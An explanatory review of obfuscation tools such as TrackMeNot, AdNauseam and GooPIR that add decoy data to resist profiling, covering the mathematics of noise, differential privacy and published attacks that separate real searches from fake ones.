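# Adding false data to resist AI profiling: how well it works, what it costs and whether it is justified

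## What noise injection is and what it is used against

Noise injection means deliberately adding false, ambiguous or misleading data to what a monitoring system collects, so that the system's operator learns less about a person. Academic writers mostly call it obfuscation. People use it against profilers, meaning the companies, police forces, employers and others that collect data about people and run models on it to infer who they are, what they want or what they will probably do next. A person's profile is the set of inferences a profiler holds about them.

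Web search is the classic case. Someone who types "good wifi-cafe Chelsea" into Google cannot hide the query, because Google has to read it in order to answer. But she can install TrackMeNot, a free browser extension that sends the search engine fake queries, or decoys, in her name. Nautilus' *How to Obfuscate*, a magazine extract from the main book on the subject, gives "telescoping halogen light" and "Savannah kennels" as examples. The extension takes its first search terms from news feeds and then picks up new ones from the results, so each user's list gradually diverges from everyone else's. The user still gets her café results, but Google's log mixes her real query with many decoys, and Google has to work out which are which.

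### Why people add noise

In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, a co-creator of TrackMeNot, define the practice as "the deliberate addition of ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to interfere with surveillance. This definition is broad enough to include the foil strips, or chaff, that Allied bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. The book also counts Tor, a network that hides where web traffic comes from. *Chaff-based profile obfuscation* (Balsa, 2019), a doctoral thesis in engineering, uses a narrower definition that excludes Tor, because noise degrades the data a profiler collects and Tor does not. The narrower definition is better for judging effectiveness, because tools that hide the sender fail in different ways from tools that corrupt the record.

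Brunton and Nissenbaum justify noise by pointing to an imbalance of power and knowledge. A person who wants to take a train, make a phone call or buy groceries can rarely refuse to be recorded, and has little say in what follows. She also doesn't know what data is kept, who will buy it, or what better software will be able to extract from it in ten years. In one of their examples, she can see a camera in a hallway but doesn't know whether somebody will run facial recognition on the footage or match its time stamps against a card payment.

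Brunton and Nissenbaum grant that most of this data collection is, in democracies, voluntary in theory, but they argue that refusing it brings growing disadvantages: less access to credit and insurance, fewer jobs, slower toll lanes and more expensive groceries. Balsa makes a similar point about consent online, where people must usually accept profiling or give up a service they need for finding work or keeping in touch with family. The argument seems much stronger for search engines, phones and public streets than for a fitness tracker.

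TrackMeNot appeared in August 2006, in response to two events. The US Department of Justice had demanded search records from Google, which fought the demand in court, while AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft complied. AOL had also published search logs without names, and a *New York Times* reporter found that some identities could still be inferred from them. On the TrackMeNot website, its developers (Nissenbaum, Daniel Howe and Vincent Toubiana) explain that they saw new laws and appeals to search companies as long-term prospects at best, and wanted something users could run at once. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) counted more than 350,000 downloads. In *Surveillance Countermeasures*, Howe describes later tools, including I Like What I See (2012), which clicks every "Like" link on Facebook, and ScareMail (2013), which adds to each email a nonsense story full of words that might interest the US National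 Security Agency. AdNauseam, which blocks the advertisements on a page and then clicks all of them in the background, followed in 2014. Other projects used noise against cameras. One was HyperFace, a textile pattern that, as Brunton and Nissenbaum explain in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, looks like many faces to facial recognition software. Work of both kinds continues. IA Defensa's *Searcher Chromium* is a current browser extension that types invented searches letter by letter, at roughly human speed. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, August 2026) described people trying physical barriers and AI-generated patterns against Flock, an American network of cameras that log passing vehicles. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) covered the clothing and car wraps of Bill Swearingen, a security researcher. The abstract of a 2025 talk by Nissenbaum, in *Ethical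 Obfuscation*, raises the question of whether generative AI now makes it possible to keep what worked in the early tools and fix their limitations.

### How a profile is made

Profiling runs through collection, linking, inference and decision, and noise can enter at each point.

Collection is the recording of events. A search engine logs a query, an advertising network logs a page visit, a camera stores a frame, and a shop stores the contents of a basket. Noise at this stage means extra or altered input: a query nobody meant, an automated click, a photograph with changed pixels, or a printed shirt. Most tools work at this stage because it is the part of the process that users can reach with their own computers or bodies.

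A record is of little use to a profiler until it is linked to a person. Cookies, logins, internet addresses and browser fingerprints (the combination of settings and hardware that distinguishes one browser from others) link records online. Faces, number plates, phone SIM cards and loyalty cards link them elsewhere, and companies then merge their own records with data they buy. Noise can create false links. Some shoppers swap loyalty cards, and the artist Leo Selvaggio handed out realistic masks of his own face so that Facebook's software would tag the wearers as him. TrackMeNot doesn't disrupt linking, because it runs inside the user's own browser and sends its decoy queries from the same place as the real ones. The search engine can still link the whole log to that user.

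Profilers make inferences with a model, usually one trained on many other people's records. An advertising profiler might label someone who has looked up flights to Lisbon with an interest segment such as "travel-europe". Other models produce a credit score or match a name to a face. Models can also infer things well beyond what a person thinks she has disclosed. Brunton and Nissenbaum's examples include pregnancy, addiction and plans to change jobs. Decoys distort the input to such a model, and they also distort the model itself if the profiler later trains on the same records.

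The profile is then used to make a decision. At its mildest, this is which advertisement to show, but it can also be a price, an insurance premium, a refused loan, a police alert or a dismissal. The person affected often cannot find out why, and sometimes nobody can. Brunton and Nissenbaum quote the legal scholar Tal Zarsky on automated selections that rest on thousands of variables and cannot be explained in human language. A user has no direct access to the decision, but she can try to swamp whoever acts on it with false data. ScareMail was based on the idea that if every email contains suspicious words, searching for them is useless.

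Otherwise, noise affects the decision only by changing what the profiler infers. Balsa points out that noise may keep a profiler from learning the truth but not from acting on a falsehood. A decoy query about debt relief could in principle count against a loan application just as a real one would.

### Why not block, encrypt or opt out

Other defences exist, and each leaves a gap that noise might fill.

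Blocking tools such as uBlock Origin and NoScript stop the browser from contacting trackers that outside companies have placed on a page. They cannot help against the site that provides the service, because that site has to receive the query or the order. Encryption doesn't help against that site either. PGP, a program for encrypting email, hides a message from the mail provider and from anyone tapping the line, but the recipient must be able to read it, just as a search engine must be able to read a query.

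Tor works against linking by hiding which computer sent a query, though the search engine still receives the query itself. This protects the user until she logs in to an account or her searches identify her, as happened with AOL's nameless logs. Cryptographers have also designed systems that let a server answer a query without learning what it was. But the server's owner has to install them, and an owner who earns money from profiles has little reason to.

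Legal opt-outs depend most on the profiler, who has to offer the choice, honour it and face a penalty for not doing so. Do Not Track was a proposed technical standard that would let a browser signal that its user did not want to be tracked. According to the Nautilus extract, powerful firms in targeted advertising frustrated it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, has more force. In 2019, Balsa found legal scholars divided over how far it would limit profiling in practice.

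Users can inject noise without the profiler's agreement, and the service stays usable. The search engine receives the genuine query unaltered, so it returns the genuine results. Balsa describes the goal as keeping the primary use of the data (answering the question) while ruining the secondary use (building the profile). However, the service gets worse to the extent that it relies on the profile, so someone who likes the recommendations a shop bases on her browsing should expect worse ones.

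A noise injection tool still depends on the profiler if the profiler also runs the store that distributes it. The TrackMeNot developers say that Google told them the extension broke the rules of its Chrome store, gave them two weeks to fix it, then blocked it the next day and notified existing users that it contained malware.

Brunton and Nissenbaum present noise as an addition to the other defences rather than a substitute, and AdNauseam combines blocking with noise in a single program.

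### Kinds of noise

Random noise consists of decoys, such as a fake search for halogen lights, chosen without regard to the model that will process them. TrackMeNot is designed to imitate how people search, but its decoys are random in this sense because its choice of queries doesn't depend on how Google's models work. Crafted noise consists of small changes or decoys that a computer has calculated to push a particular kind of model towards a wrong answer. A car wrap is crafted noise if software has tuned its pattern to make a vehicle detector misread the car.

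Anyone can produce random noise without knowing anything about the profiler, which suits people who can't find out how they are being profiled. To craft noise, a user needs the model itself, a way to send it inputs and see its answers, or a stand-in that behaves similarly enough (a surrogate model). But she may need to change far less, such as some pixels in a photograph, whereas random noise would need a large volume of false records.

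Noise also differs in when it acts. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, as when someone doctors every portrait she puts online in the hope that a recognition system will learn the wrong face. Evasion alters the input to a finished model, as when someone walks past a camera in patterned glasses that make the system take her for somebody else. Many face recognition systems don't retrain for each new person and simply compare a new picture with stored ones. Corrupting the stored pictures is similar enough to be called poisoning too, although NIST ties the word to training.

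A single fake search can make a model's inferences from the user's log less accurate. If the log goes into the next round of training, the same search can also make a later model slightly less accurate about everyone.

The terms "attacker" and "adversary" can be confusing because different sources use them for opposite sides. NIST writes from the point of view of the model's owner, so its "attacker" would be the woman in the patterned glasses. Privacy researchers such as Balsa write from her point of view, so their "adversary" is the profiler.

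### Four aims

Whether a tool works depends on its user's goal. Brunton and Nissenbaum list six goals, from gaining a few minutes to expressing protest, and Howe reduces them to protection, expression and subversion. It helps to separate four goals when weighing test results: hiding one fact, spoiling the whole profile, making profiling less profitable, and protest.

Someone who wants to hide one fact, such as a pregnancy, may not care if the profiler gets everything else right. She needs decoys that compete with that fact. If she has looked up a maternity clinic, a hundred fake searches about lighting do little to hide it. Some of the decoys need to be searches that a pregnant person, or someone with another reason to visit a clinic, might plausibly make.

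To spoil a whole profile, false data has to cover many parts of a person's life. In 2012 the developer Kevin Ludlow entered hundreds of invented events into his Facebook timeline, including marriages, two cancers and service in several foreign armies. He wanted to make the advertising system's guesses about him less accurate, and did not expect any reader to believe the events. He also thought that if many people did the same, profiles with so many events would not be hard to spot and drop from a larger analysis.

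Making profiling less profitable is easier in one respect, because noise can do it even when the profiler filters out every decoy, provided the filtering costs something. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, a 2011 paper, lists adding to the time or cost of sorting good data from bad as a possible motive. Howe supports the idea with the figure that 80 per cent of data-mining work goes into cleaning and preparing data. That figure rests partly on what one analyst heard from asking colleagues, and it is thin evidence for what extra noise would cost a company the size of Google. AdNauseam targets revenue more directly by clicking on advertisements that nobody saw. Advertisers often pay by the click, so these clicks give them a reason to distrust the bill.

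Protest has to be noticed, which conflicts with the other aims. Howe observes that noise no profiler could detect would protect perfectly but express almost nothing. ScareMail is near the opposite extreme. A determined agency could recognise its text and remove it, and the tool was always more a public argument about bulk surveillance than a way to protect anyone's email. TrackMeNot falls somewhere between, since a search engine can easily see that a user's query count has jumped but may still not know which queries are fake. Howe points out that an advertising network could respond to AdNauseam by discarding every click from anyone who runs it. The noise would then corrupt no data, but the network would be ignoring the people who had objected to its attention.

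## How much protection noise can give in principle

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a search engine sorts searches into ten topics. Over a few months, a user makes 250 real searches, of which 150 are about travel, none are about gardening and 100 are spread thinly over the other eight topics. Her software also sends 750 decoys, each on a randomly chosen topic, so three quarters of the searches in her log are fake.

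Each topic receives about 75 decoys, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation in such a count) of about 8. The log therefore shows about 225 travel searches and 75 gardening searches. The extra 150 travel searches are about eighteen times the standard deviation, so her interest in travel is still plain, even if nobody at the search engine knows which of the 225 are real.

The search engine can also recover her real profile. Anyone can read the code of a free browser extension and work out how it distributes its decoys. The rest is arithmetic:

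real share = (observed share − noise share × decoy share) ÷ (1 − noise share)

The real share is the fraction of her genuine searches on a topic, and the observed share is the fraction of all logged searches on that topic. The decoy share is the fraction of decoys on that topic, and the noise share is the fraction of all logged searches that are decoys. For travel, the formula gives (0.225 − 0.75 × 0.1) ÷ 0.25 = 0.6, which matches her 150 travel searches out of 250 genuine ones. For gardening, it gives zero. The formula follows from treating the observed profile as a weighted average of the real and decoy profiles, as Balsa does. A profiler who doesn't know the noise share can estimate it from the tool's default settings and the total number of searches.

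The noise has reduced travel's share of her profile from 60 per cent to 22.5 per cent, which looks like a large distortion. Some designers of noise tools have measured protection by this distance between the real profile and the observed one. Balsa rejects the measure because a profiler who knows the rule that produced the distortion can work out the real profile from the observed one.

The observer's estimate of the travel share becomes more accurate as the log grows. With 1,000 searches, chance variation in the decoys leaves a typical error of about 3.3 percentage points. If the user continues in the same way for four times as long, the error falls to about 1.6 points, because her real travel searches grow in proportion to time while the chance variation in the decoys grows only with its square root. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, in *Do dummies pay off?*, describe a similar problem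 in anonymous messaging, where persistent patterns let an observer rebuild people's profiles even though the system hides who sent each message.

Adding more random noise increases protection, but only slowly. To bring the travel excess down to twice the chance variation, the software would have to send 62,500 decoys, or 250 for every real search. But if she continued at this rate for four times as long, the excess would climb back to four times the chance variation.

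Noise hides occasional interests much better. If she had made three searches about gardening, the log would show about 78 instead of 75, and the profiler could not tell from that count whether the extra three were real or due to chance. Subtraction therefore recovers strong habits but tends to miss rare events, which helps somebody who wants to hide one visit to a clinic's website. The protection is weaker if the profiler also reads the individual searches.

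### A profiler who knows the tool

Balsa published a general model of this contest with Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz in 2012 and later expanded it in the thesis. The user's tool must choose how many decoy searches to send, their topics, wording and timing, and whether to click on the results. To build a profile, the profiler assigns each search to one or more topics ("red wine" might count towards both alcohol and health) and then weights the searches, perhaps favouring recent ones. The tool's designer usually has to guess how the profiler does both.

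The model assumes a capable profiler that can install the tool, study it and design an attack against it. The profiler may already know a good deal about the user and about how people generally search. But it keeps answering her searches and doesn't tamper with them. Cryptographers call such an opponent "honest but curious".

The profiler can attack at two levels. In decoy classification, it labels each search as real or fake, using the search's wording, timing, meaning or the technical data the browser sends with it. In profile filtering, it corrects the totals, as in the subtraction above. A profiler can use both, first throwing out the obvious decoys and then correcting the totals for the rest.

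Balsa scores the result of classification in two ways. Deniability is the fraction of the searches labelled real that are decoys. If it is high, a user confronted with an embarrassing search can plausibly blame the software. Undetectability is the fraction of a user's real searches that the profiler labels fake. If the decoys were indistinguishable from real searches, a profiler looking for 250 real searches among the 1,000 could only pick at random. It would pick about 188 decoys and miss about 188 real searches, so both scores would be 75 per cent, the same as the noise share.

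Evenly spread decoys still reveal something about which searches are real, even if each one reads exactly like a human search. Two thirds of the travel searches in the log are real. A profiler who labels all 225 of them real, and everything else fake, is wrong about only 75 of them, so deniability falls to 33 per cent.

A designer could respond by basing decoys on the user's real searches. Rebollo-Monedero and Forné, whose design Balsa analyses, proposed sending decoys only on topics where the user falls short of a target profile, starting with the largest shortfall. Their target was the average profile of all users, but a flat profile makes a simpler example. In the travel example, 1,250 decoys would raise each of the other nine topics to 150, the same as travel. In general, the noise share has to reach 1 − (target share ÷ real share) for the topic that most exceeds its target, which here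 is 1 − (0.1 ÷ 0.6), or 83 per cent.

At that point the simple subtraction no longer works, because the decoys' distribution now depends on her real searches, which the profiler is trying to infer. A profiler who estimates the noise share learns that no topic took up more than 60 per cent of her real searches, but cannot tell from the counts which topic, if any, took up that much. Balsa still considers the protection poor, since the profiler can combine such limits with knowledge of which profiles are common. In this example, though, it is far better than the protection from 750 random decoys.

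If the tool sends fewer decoys than the full amount, the user may be worse off than with random noise. With 750 decoys, the other nine topics reach only about 94 searches each, and travel still stands out at 150. As Balsa points out, the profiler also knows that this kind of tool never sends decoys on a topic that is already above its target. Every travel search in the log must therefore be real, and the user can't deny any of them.

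Balsa also measures protection in bits, by how much a log reduces the profiler's uncertainty. This helps in comparing designs because it doesn't depend on a particular attack, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that, after reading the log, a profiler gives one profile a 50 per cent chance of being right and splits the rest evenly among a million others. The remaining uncertainty is about 11 bits, the same as for an even choice among some 2,000 profiles, even though the profiler's first guess will be right half the time.

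Deniability also doesn't account for what the searches mean. In one of Balsa's examples, a user searches for Karl Marx and the tool adds two decoys. One tool might add Friedrich Engels and Rosa Luxemburg, and another Charles Darwin and Leonardo da Vinci. Both give a deniability of two thirds, but only the second helps hide an interest in communism, and even it would not hide an interest that fits all three names.

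### Hiding one search in a block

*Web Privacy* (Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems by defining protection by an attacker's chance of winning a game. Each time the user searches, her tool sends a block of N different searches, exactly one of which is real. They arrive together, so their timing doesn't reveal the real one. A topic is the set of all searches within a chosen distance of a central search, using any reasonable measure of similarity in meaning.

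In the indistinguishability game, the attacker looks at a block of N searches and wins by picking the real one. Blind guessing wins with probability 1/N, so no tool can reduce the best possible attacker's chance of winning below that. A tool has perfect indistinguishability if it keeps that chance at exactly 1/N.

In the coverage game, the attacker looks at the block and names a topic, and wins if the real search falls within it. Houssiau and colleagues use the search "Hiking in Sardinia" to explain why this game is needed. If a tool surrounded that search with misspelled copies, the attacker would struggle to identify the original but could easily name the topic.

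In the imprecision game, the attacker gets the block, learns the topic of the real search and has to pick out that search. Houssiau and colleagues introduced the game to test whether protection is "future-proof", since profilers keep logs for a long time and may learn more later. For example, if the hiker books a flight to Italy, a block with only one search about European holidays no longer hides which search is real.

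A tool's score in each game is the best attacker's probability of winning, so a lower score means better protection. Theorem 1 shows that the coverage and imprecision scores are never lower than the indistinguishability score. An attacker who can pick out the real search can also name its topic. If the attacker is told the topic in advance, they can ignore it and still pick out the real search. A profiler that can find the real search 80 per cent of the time can therefore learn the topic at least 80 per cent of the time, however varied the decoys are. Researchers have already separated real from fake searches in several tools, so this limit matters in practice.

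Theorem 2 applies to the best case, in which indistinguishability is perfect. It also requires that the topic the attacker learns is no broader than the topic the user wants to hide. Under these conditions,

coverage score × imprecision score ≥ 1/N

Suppose a block contains N searches, each equally likely to be the real one, and its most common topic accounts for m of them. An attacker who guesses that topic is right with probability m/N. An attacker who already knows the real topic has at most m searches to choose from, so can pick the real one with probability at least 1/m. The product of these two probabilities is therefore at least 1/N. The full proof extends this to blocks whose composition varies from one search to the next.

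With N = 100, the best a tool can do looks like this:

| Topics in the block | Searches on each topic | Chance of guessing the topic | Chance of finding the search once the topic is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

To hide the topic perfectly, a tool must put every search on a different topic, so anyone who later learns the topic can identify the exact search. If the tool instead balances hiding the topic and hiding the exact search evenly, 99 decoys per real search give the attacker a 10 per cent chance in each game. Reducing both chances to 1 per cent would take 10,000 searches every time. The user in the travel example sends three decoys for each real search (N = 4), so an even balance would leave the attacker a 50 per cent chance in each game.

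These figures are limits, and even a simple tool may fall well short of them. Houssiau and colleagues tested a tool of their own design with blocks of ten. They represented searches as a million random points in a square and treated nearby points as similar in meaning. The tool picked several small areas, one containing the real search, and drew its decoys from them. Spreading the decoys over more areas made the topic harder to guess and the search easier to find, as the theorem predicts. But for most settings the product of the two scores was noticeably above the limit of 1/10. The tool came closest to the limit when it put all its decoys right around the real search, which protected the search almost perfectly but gave the topic no protection.

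Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, who has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the tool works and how likely the user is to make any given search. A real profiler will know less, and Houssiau and colleagues think that relaxing these assumptions could give better guarantees. Other assumptions favour the user. The model covers a single search, with no clicks or follow-up searches. But people search for a hotel and then for the bus from the airport, and a profiler can use the second search to work out which part of the earlier block was real.

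Perfect indistinguishability is also a generous assumption. Houssiau and colleagues conjecture that the two scores always multiply to at least the indistinguishability score. If they are right, a tool whose real searches the attacker can spot 20 per cent of the time could not keep both scores below about 45 per cent.

The attacker in this model already knows the user's profile, so the theorems are about hiding a single search and do not show whether noise can stop a profiler from learning the profile. Hiding single searches also conflicts with hiding the profile. Against someone who knows the user's habits, a decoy passes as real only if she was just as likely to make that search herself. Over many blocks, perfectly indistinguishable decoys must therefore cover topics in the same proportions as her real searches. In the travel example, 450 of the 750 decoys would be about travel, and travel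 would make up 60 per cent of the log, the same as without noise. Decoys that flatten the profile have to depart from her habits, which makes them easier to spot for anyone who already knows those habits.

### Noise of known strength

Survey researchers have used noise for much longer, in a method called randomised response. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever used heroin. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A "yes" does not prove that she has used heroin, since the coin may have produced it.

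The researchers can still learn how common heroin use is. If 2,000 people out of 10,000 have used it, about 3,500 will answer "yes". Half of the answers are noise and half of the noise is "yes", so the formula from the search example gives (0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The profiler could use this subtraction to undo the search user's protection because it had many records from that one person. The researchers have only one answer from each person, so subtraction reveals only the total.

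Local differential privacy turns this into a general guarantee. In the version Balsa uses, a method of adding noise satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two possible truths and any set of possible outputs,

probability of the output under one truth ≤ e^ε × probability of the output under the other

In the coin example, a person who has used heroin says "yes" with probability 3/4 and a person who hasn't does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. An ε of zero would mean the answer carries no information.

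The guarantee limits how far an answer can shift anyone's opinion, whatever else they know. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance that a particular person had used heroin can move to at most 25 per cent after hearing "yes". The guarantee doesn't limit what the listener ends up believing, so a listener who was already 90 per cent sure would now be about 96 per cent sure.

The protection also weakens with every fresh answer. If the survey asks the same person the same question ten times, and she tosses new coins each time, the ratios multiply and the epsilons add up. The limit rises from 3 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is too high to protect her much. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) applies the same reasoning to location statistics, where each person's risk grows with the number of observations. Mathematicians have found tighter ways to add up the loss, but better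 accounting doesn't reduce the number of noisy answers needed, as *A Bernstein-Type Variance-Adaptive PMW Mechanism for DP Query Release* (2026) explains for databases whose operator adds the noise.

In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker tried to reconstruct private values from repeated answers, each with fresh noise. The attacker's average error fell from 16.5 per cent to 8.6 per cent after eight further answers and to 5.9 per cent after sixteen. Plain averaging would have cut the error about fourfold, so the loss of protection was somewhat slower than the textbook rate, but still large. Adding noise to the underlying values once and computing every answer from the noisy version kept the protection constant. A survey respondent could likewise toss her coins once and repeat the result. This works less well for searches, because people rarely repeat a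 search word for word and more often make a series of related ones.

Local differential privacy usually needs a collector who cooperates. The survey works because the researchers accept an answer that may be false. A search engine can't work this way, because a user who replaces her search with a random one gets results for the random one. Noise tools always send the real search, which makes the strict guarantee almost impossible to meet. If "maternity clinic" doesn't appear in the log, the profiler knows for certain that the user did not search for it. Preventing that certainty would require a log containing every search she might conceivably have made.

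Balsa therefore considers weaker versions, including one that gives strong protection only between similar sets of activity. Whether this is enough depends on what the user wants to hide. In Balsa's example, translated here from searches to phone location, one person wants to hide where she is within her city and another wants to hide which city he is in. The same setting protects the first person well but the second badly, because most of the decoys it produces are nearby places.

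For noise to protect people, the collector also has to set a fixed list of possible answers, limit how often people give them and avoid collecting the same fact by another route. A company that profits from detailed profiles has fewer reasons to do this than a survey team that wants honest answers.

### Signal and noise

In *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2019) is "generally skeptical" of noise tools. He sees obfuscation as a signal-to-noise problem in which "adding random noise doesn't do much to obfuscate the signal". The travel example supports him when the user's interests are strong and lasting and the decoys are random. His doubt seems less justified for rare searches, or for decoys that a tool chooses in response to the user's behaviour.

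Schneier allows one exception, writing that noise "might be enough" against broad systems of corporate surveillance with a financial motive. He doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is the cost of filtering out the noise. An intelligence agency interested in one person may pay an analyst to do it, while an advertising company dealing with millions of people will do it only if it is profitable.

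David Leppik, a reader who commented under Schneier's post, doubted that fake "likes" would hide real ones even from advertisers. He argued that the number of interests a person has makes no difference to their systems, which simply add them together. The travel example supports his argument. A company that did no filtering would still see 225 travel searches against an average of 86 for the other topics, and would keep showing the user advertisements for flights. It would lose the money it spent on showing her gardening tools. An engineer could prevent most of that loss by writing the subtraction once and running it on everyone with the same tool, but this is unlikely to be worth the trouble while those users are few.

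## Fake search queries

### How TrackMeNot makes its decoys

TrackMeNot keeps a list of 100 to 200 possible searches, which it first fills from news feeds. It sends entries at random and gradually replaces them with phrases from the results. It also takes phrases from the results of the user's own searches, so the list drifts towards their interests.

Peddinti and Saxena read the extension's code for *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010) and found that it sometimes cuts a search down to its longest word or puts it in quotation marks before sending it. Sometimes it also repeats one of the search's words with a minus sign in front, which few people would type because it tells the search engine to both look for the word and exclude it.

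The user sets how often the program sends decoys, from ten a minute to one an hour, and the program randomly varies the delay between them. An optional "burst mode" sends a batch of decoys whenever the user searches, so that the real search arrives among them. Some bursts repeat one long search with different words missing, to look like someone rephrasing a question.

The decoy searches carry the same technical browser details as the user's real searches. The program also opens some of the results, but it skips advertisements to avoid costing anyone money, so a search followed by a click on an advertisement is almost certainly real.

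The first version of TrackMeNot, from 2006, drew its decoys from a fixed list of words, so the search engine could be sure that any search outside the list was real. The developers fixed this within a month. In *TrackMeNot*, Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011) described a more thorough redesign. The new version would learn which of some 600 broad topics the user searched for, then take its decoys from news feeds on those topics. A search engine would still learn that the user was interested in travel, but not which travel searches were real. Toubiana and colleagues thought this a realistic goal, because a broad topic reveals little and hiding the topics as well would require far more decoys. The redesign was therefore not meant to falsify the whole profile.

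They also hoped that a popular tool would protect people who had never installed it, because anyone could blame an embarrassing search on the software. That excuse works only if the search engine can't tell who is running the extension.

### Sorting real searches from fake ones

Peddinti and Saxena needed real searches to test TrackMeNot but did not expect volunteers to share theirs, so they used the logs that AOL had published in 2006. They picked 60 of the 650,000 people in those logs and replayed each person's May searches to Google through a Firefox browser running the extension. The searches from March and April represented the history that a search engine already holds when somebody installs TrackMeNot. They also ran a separate copy of the extension for a week and collected 42,334 decoy queries.

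They then trained ordinary, freely available classifiers (programs that learn to sort items from labelled examples) on the old searches and the collected decoys. On average, the classifiers correctly identified 48.88 per cent of a person's real searches and misclassified only 0.02 per cent of the decoys as real.

The second figure matters because decoys usually outnumber real searches. TrackMeNot sends 7,200 decoys a month if it runs day and night at ten an hour. If the user makes 100 real searches in that month, the search engine would label about 49 of them and one or two decoys as real, so her deniability would be only about 3 per cent.

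Classifiers told real searches from decoys mainly by their wording, and timing hardly helped. For one person, a classifier that saw only the words found 93 per cent of the real searches, while one that saw only the times found 14 per cent. Sending more decoys made little difference. Peddinti and Saxena tried five rates with another person's searches, and their most consistent classifier found 56 per cent of the real ones at every rate, even ten decoys a minute. Adding decoys should not lower that share if the classifier judges each search by its own words.

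The search engine needs a person's own search history to pick out their real searches. When Peddinti and Saxena trained classifiers on somebody else's searches, the classifiers recovered none of the real searches of the three people tested. With the right history, they found every real search for a few people but fewer than 10 per cent for others, often those who had searched too little for the classifiers to learn much.

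Toubiana and colleagues replied that the classifiers had mistaken half of the real searches for decoys. They also objected that Peddinti and Saxena had kept the default settings and never restarted the browsers, which stopped the extension from refreshing its news feeds. The objection about restarting is fair, but most users would have the default settings, and a profiler that can identify half of someone's searches with hardly any mistakes has plenty of data for a profile. The dates may be a bigger problem, because the real searches came from 2006 and the decoys from news published years later. Names in the news could therefore have helped the classifiers tell them apart.

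An attacker can try to separate real searches from decoys even without a record of the user's past searches. People often make several related searches in a row, but TrackMeNot picked its decoys at random, so neighbouring decoys usually had nothing to do with each other. In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) therefore grouped the searches in a log by similarity of meaning and labelled everything in the largest group real.

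In two logs from a single day's use, with 79 and 131 searches, every search in the largest group was real, although the method found only 15 and 25 per cent of the user's searches. In a log of 600 searches, most of the largest group were decoys. Over a longer period, TrackMeNot uses up its list and sends several phrases from the same news story, which then form groups of their own. A profiler could avoid this by splitting a long log into short periods. The test shows that the weakness exists, but four logs from a handful of users are too few to show much about how common it is.

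### SimAttack

Petit and colleagues made the largest of these tests in *SimAttack* (2016). They thought earlier work had included too many people who rarely searched, so they chose 100 very active AOL users, each with at least 500 searches over three months. Two thirds of each person's searches served as the history. They mixed the remaining third with 14,880 decoys per person, which their own copy of TrackMeNot made from 2014 news headlines. To check that the eight-year gap between the logs and the headlines didn't make the task trivial, they compared vocabularies and found that 85.6 per cent of the words in the decoys also appeared in the AOL logs. This helps, but a word can appear in both sets and still be far more common in one.

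The attack itself is simple. It scores how alike two searches are with a standard formula, Dice's coefficient:

similarity = 2 × words in common ÷ (words in first search + words in second search)

"Cheap flights Lisbon" and "flights Porto" share one word and have five words in total, so their similarity score is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The attack compares each new search with everything in the user's history, combines the scores, giving the closest matches the most weight, and labels the search real if the result is above a threshold. If the attacker knows which news feeds the user's extension reads, they can generate decoys from the same feeds and check whether a new search is more like the decoys or the user's history.

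Petit and colleagues also tried the attack on people who sent their searches through an anonymity network such as Tor. The attacker then had to work out both which of the 100 users had made a search and whether the search was real.

| Protection | Attacker knows the news feeds | Real searches found | Share of searches labelled real that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackMeNot | No | 36.8% | 62.4% |
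| TrackMeNot | Yes | 45.3% | 87.1% |
| Anonymity network alone | – | 36.7% | 42.9% |
| Both together | No | 20.5% | 40.7% |
| Both together | Yes | 35.4% | 14.7% |

An attacker that knows the feeds does clearly better against TrackMeNot alone, and a search engine can guess the feeds of anyone who keeps the defaults. The two defences work better together. In the last row, the attacker finds about a third of the real searches, but more than five out of six of the searches it labels real are decoys or belong to somebody else.

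As in 2010, the number of decoys did not change the share of real searches that the attack found, but it did change how often the attack was wrong. With only one decoy an hour, nearly every search it labelled real was real. Petit and colleagues also ran logistic regression, one of the classifiers that Peddinti and Saxena had used, on the new data. Only 29.8 per cent of the searches it labelled real were real, so the tiny error rate from 2010 doesn't seem to hold for every user and setting.

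The attack misses searches that share no words with anything the user has typed before, because it scores them zero and classifies them as decoys. In the test of the anonymity network alone, about three quarters of the searches that the attack failed to trace were of this kind. This helps someone who wants to hide one fact, since a first search for a maternity clinic would probably go undetected. Subtraction has the same weakness. People with a short search history, such as those with new accounts, are also better protected. With only 5 per cent of the user's history, the attack found 15.3 per cent of real searches instead of 45.3 per cent.

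### GooPIR and other designs

Petit and colleagues ran the same attack on GooPIR, a program that joins the real search and its decoys with the word OR and sends them to Google as a single request. To make a decoy, GooPIR replaces each word in the real search with a dictionary word that people use about as often, so a two-word search gets two-word decoys. It adds three decoys by default. Google returns results for the real search and the decoys together, and GooPIR tries to hide the decoy results.

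With seven decoys, the attack picked the real search 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with one time in eight for blind guessing. With one decoy, it picked correctly 60.2 per cent of the time and gave no answer in another 31 per cent of cases, because neither search resembled the user's history. An attacker who tossed a coin in those cases would be right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for blind guessing. Choosing decoy words that are as common as the real ones does not make the decoys resemble the user's past searches.

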